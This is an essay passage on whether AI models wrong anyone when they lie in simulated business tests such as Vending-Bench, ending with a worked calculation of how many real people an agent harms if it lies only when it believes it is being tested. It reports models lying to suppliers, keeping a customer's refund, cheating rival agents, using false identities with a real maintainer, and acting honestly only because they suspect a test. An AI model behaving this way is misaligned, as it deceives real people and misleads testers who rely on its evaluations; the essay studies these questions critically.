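Simulated customers are the most obvious candidates for someone the model's lies could wrong, but they have the weakest claim. If no real person paid for anything or expects a refund, there is no customer whose consent the model needs. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the model could still deceive a simulated supplier if the supplier's decisions depend on accepting what the model says. But a chess player who sets a trap for a computer also gets it to act on a mistake, and nobody thinks she has wronged it.

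The rival models are harder to dismiss, if only because people disagree about whether such systems could have interests. If they can be wronged, the defences offered in the case of France apply poorly to them. Nobody asked Kimi K3 whether it wanted to compete, and an agent threatened with shutdown hasn't freely accepted the risks of the game. In defence of Sol and Opus 5, each of the three models might have done the same to the others, which makes the contest more equal, but none of them chose to take part.

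A lie to a simulated supplier doesn't deceive Andon Labs, which set up the test to see such lies and can read them in the transcripts. A model that tells the truth because it suspects a test is a greater concern. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* makes a similar point, that refusing to lie in Vending-Bench could itself be a way of deceiving whoever is grading. A company that relied on those results might put the model in charge of real customers. The model's apparent honesty would then have misled the testers, whereas open lying would have given them useful information.

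Opus 4.6 may have wronged nobody when it lied to a supplier, kept a customer's refund and cheated its competitors in a simulated business. A Kantian might say that a liar always wrongs herself, but this applies to a model only if it can have duties to itself. The lies still matter to people the model will deal with later, just as a surgeon's carelessness with a practice dummy matters to her patients.

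Lies in a simulated business can be evidence of how a model will behave, or they can be part of training that makes it more dishonest. Vending-Bench tests a finished model, so going through it didn't make Opus 5 more dishonest. Training does change a model, and Anthropic said that Opus 4.7's business training had contributed to dishonesty. That training is closer to game-playing than the insecure code experiment was, since dealing with hostile agents is also most of what a Diplomacy player does. But the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 isn't a controlled experiment, and it doesn't show whether a model could learn to bluff only where everyone has agreed to it. Anthropic said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty.

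By the time of Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its agents were running seven real vending machines with more than 500 users, who could request new items on Slack. None of those users had agreed to lose a refund in a simulation, or knew what the agents did in one. Agents can also mislead people who aren't customers. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had used false identities with a real software maintainer.

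Petersson's slides, as AI Engineer reproduces them, propose either more realistic simulations or tests in the real world. A real-world test would avoid the question of what the model treats as real, but it would expose people to whatever the model does. Andon Labs could follow the practice researchers use for authorized deception and tell customers that an AI runs the machine, that it may mislead them about prices or stock, and that Andon Labs will repay any money they lose. People who just want a drink could then buy one elsewhere.

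### Wrong one time in twenty

Suppose an agent lies only when it believes a negotiation is simulated. It is 95 per cent sure of this in each of 1,000 negotiations, and it is right 95 per cent of the time. It will lie to about 950 simulated suppliers and 50 real people. If each lie costs its victim $40, the real people lose $2,000 in total. The agent can't apologise or pay them back, because it doesn't know which negotiations were real.

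A man who shouted "fire" in a crowded theatre because he was 95 per cent sure that everyone there was an actor would get little sympathy if he was wrong, even though 95 per cent sounds like a high standard. He might be less to blame for his mistake, like France when she takes England's sister for a late replacement, but his audience hadn't agreed to the joke. Nor had the 50 people agreed to anything, unlike England when he listened to France's ten statements.

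The mistakes may also be spread unevenly. If the agent treats round prices and oddly cheerful emails as signs of a simulation, it will mistake every real small firm with both traits for a simulated one, and a single supplier could receive most of the lies it tells to real businesses.

It is also unclear whether models can reach 95 per cent accuracy in the cases that matter. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Opus 4.8 could easily tell Anthropic's fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble when the test used a realistic copy of the setting in which it writes code. If testers succeed in making simulations more realistic, agents will also mistake real business for a simulation more often, and an agent that lies whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will lie to more real people. At 80 per cent accuracy, it would lie to about 200 of every 1,000 real people it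 dealt with.

Everyone at a Diplomacy table knows that they are playing and can stop to ask, but the vending agent can only suspect that its business is simulated. If it tells the truth in all 1,000 negotiations, it gives up some simulated money in 950 of them and real money in the other 50. The real money is only what it would have gained by deceiving somebody.
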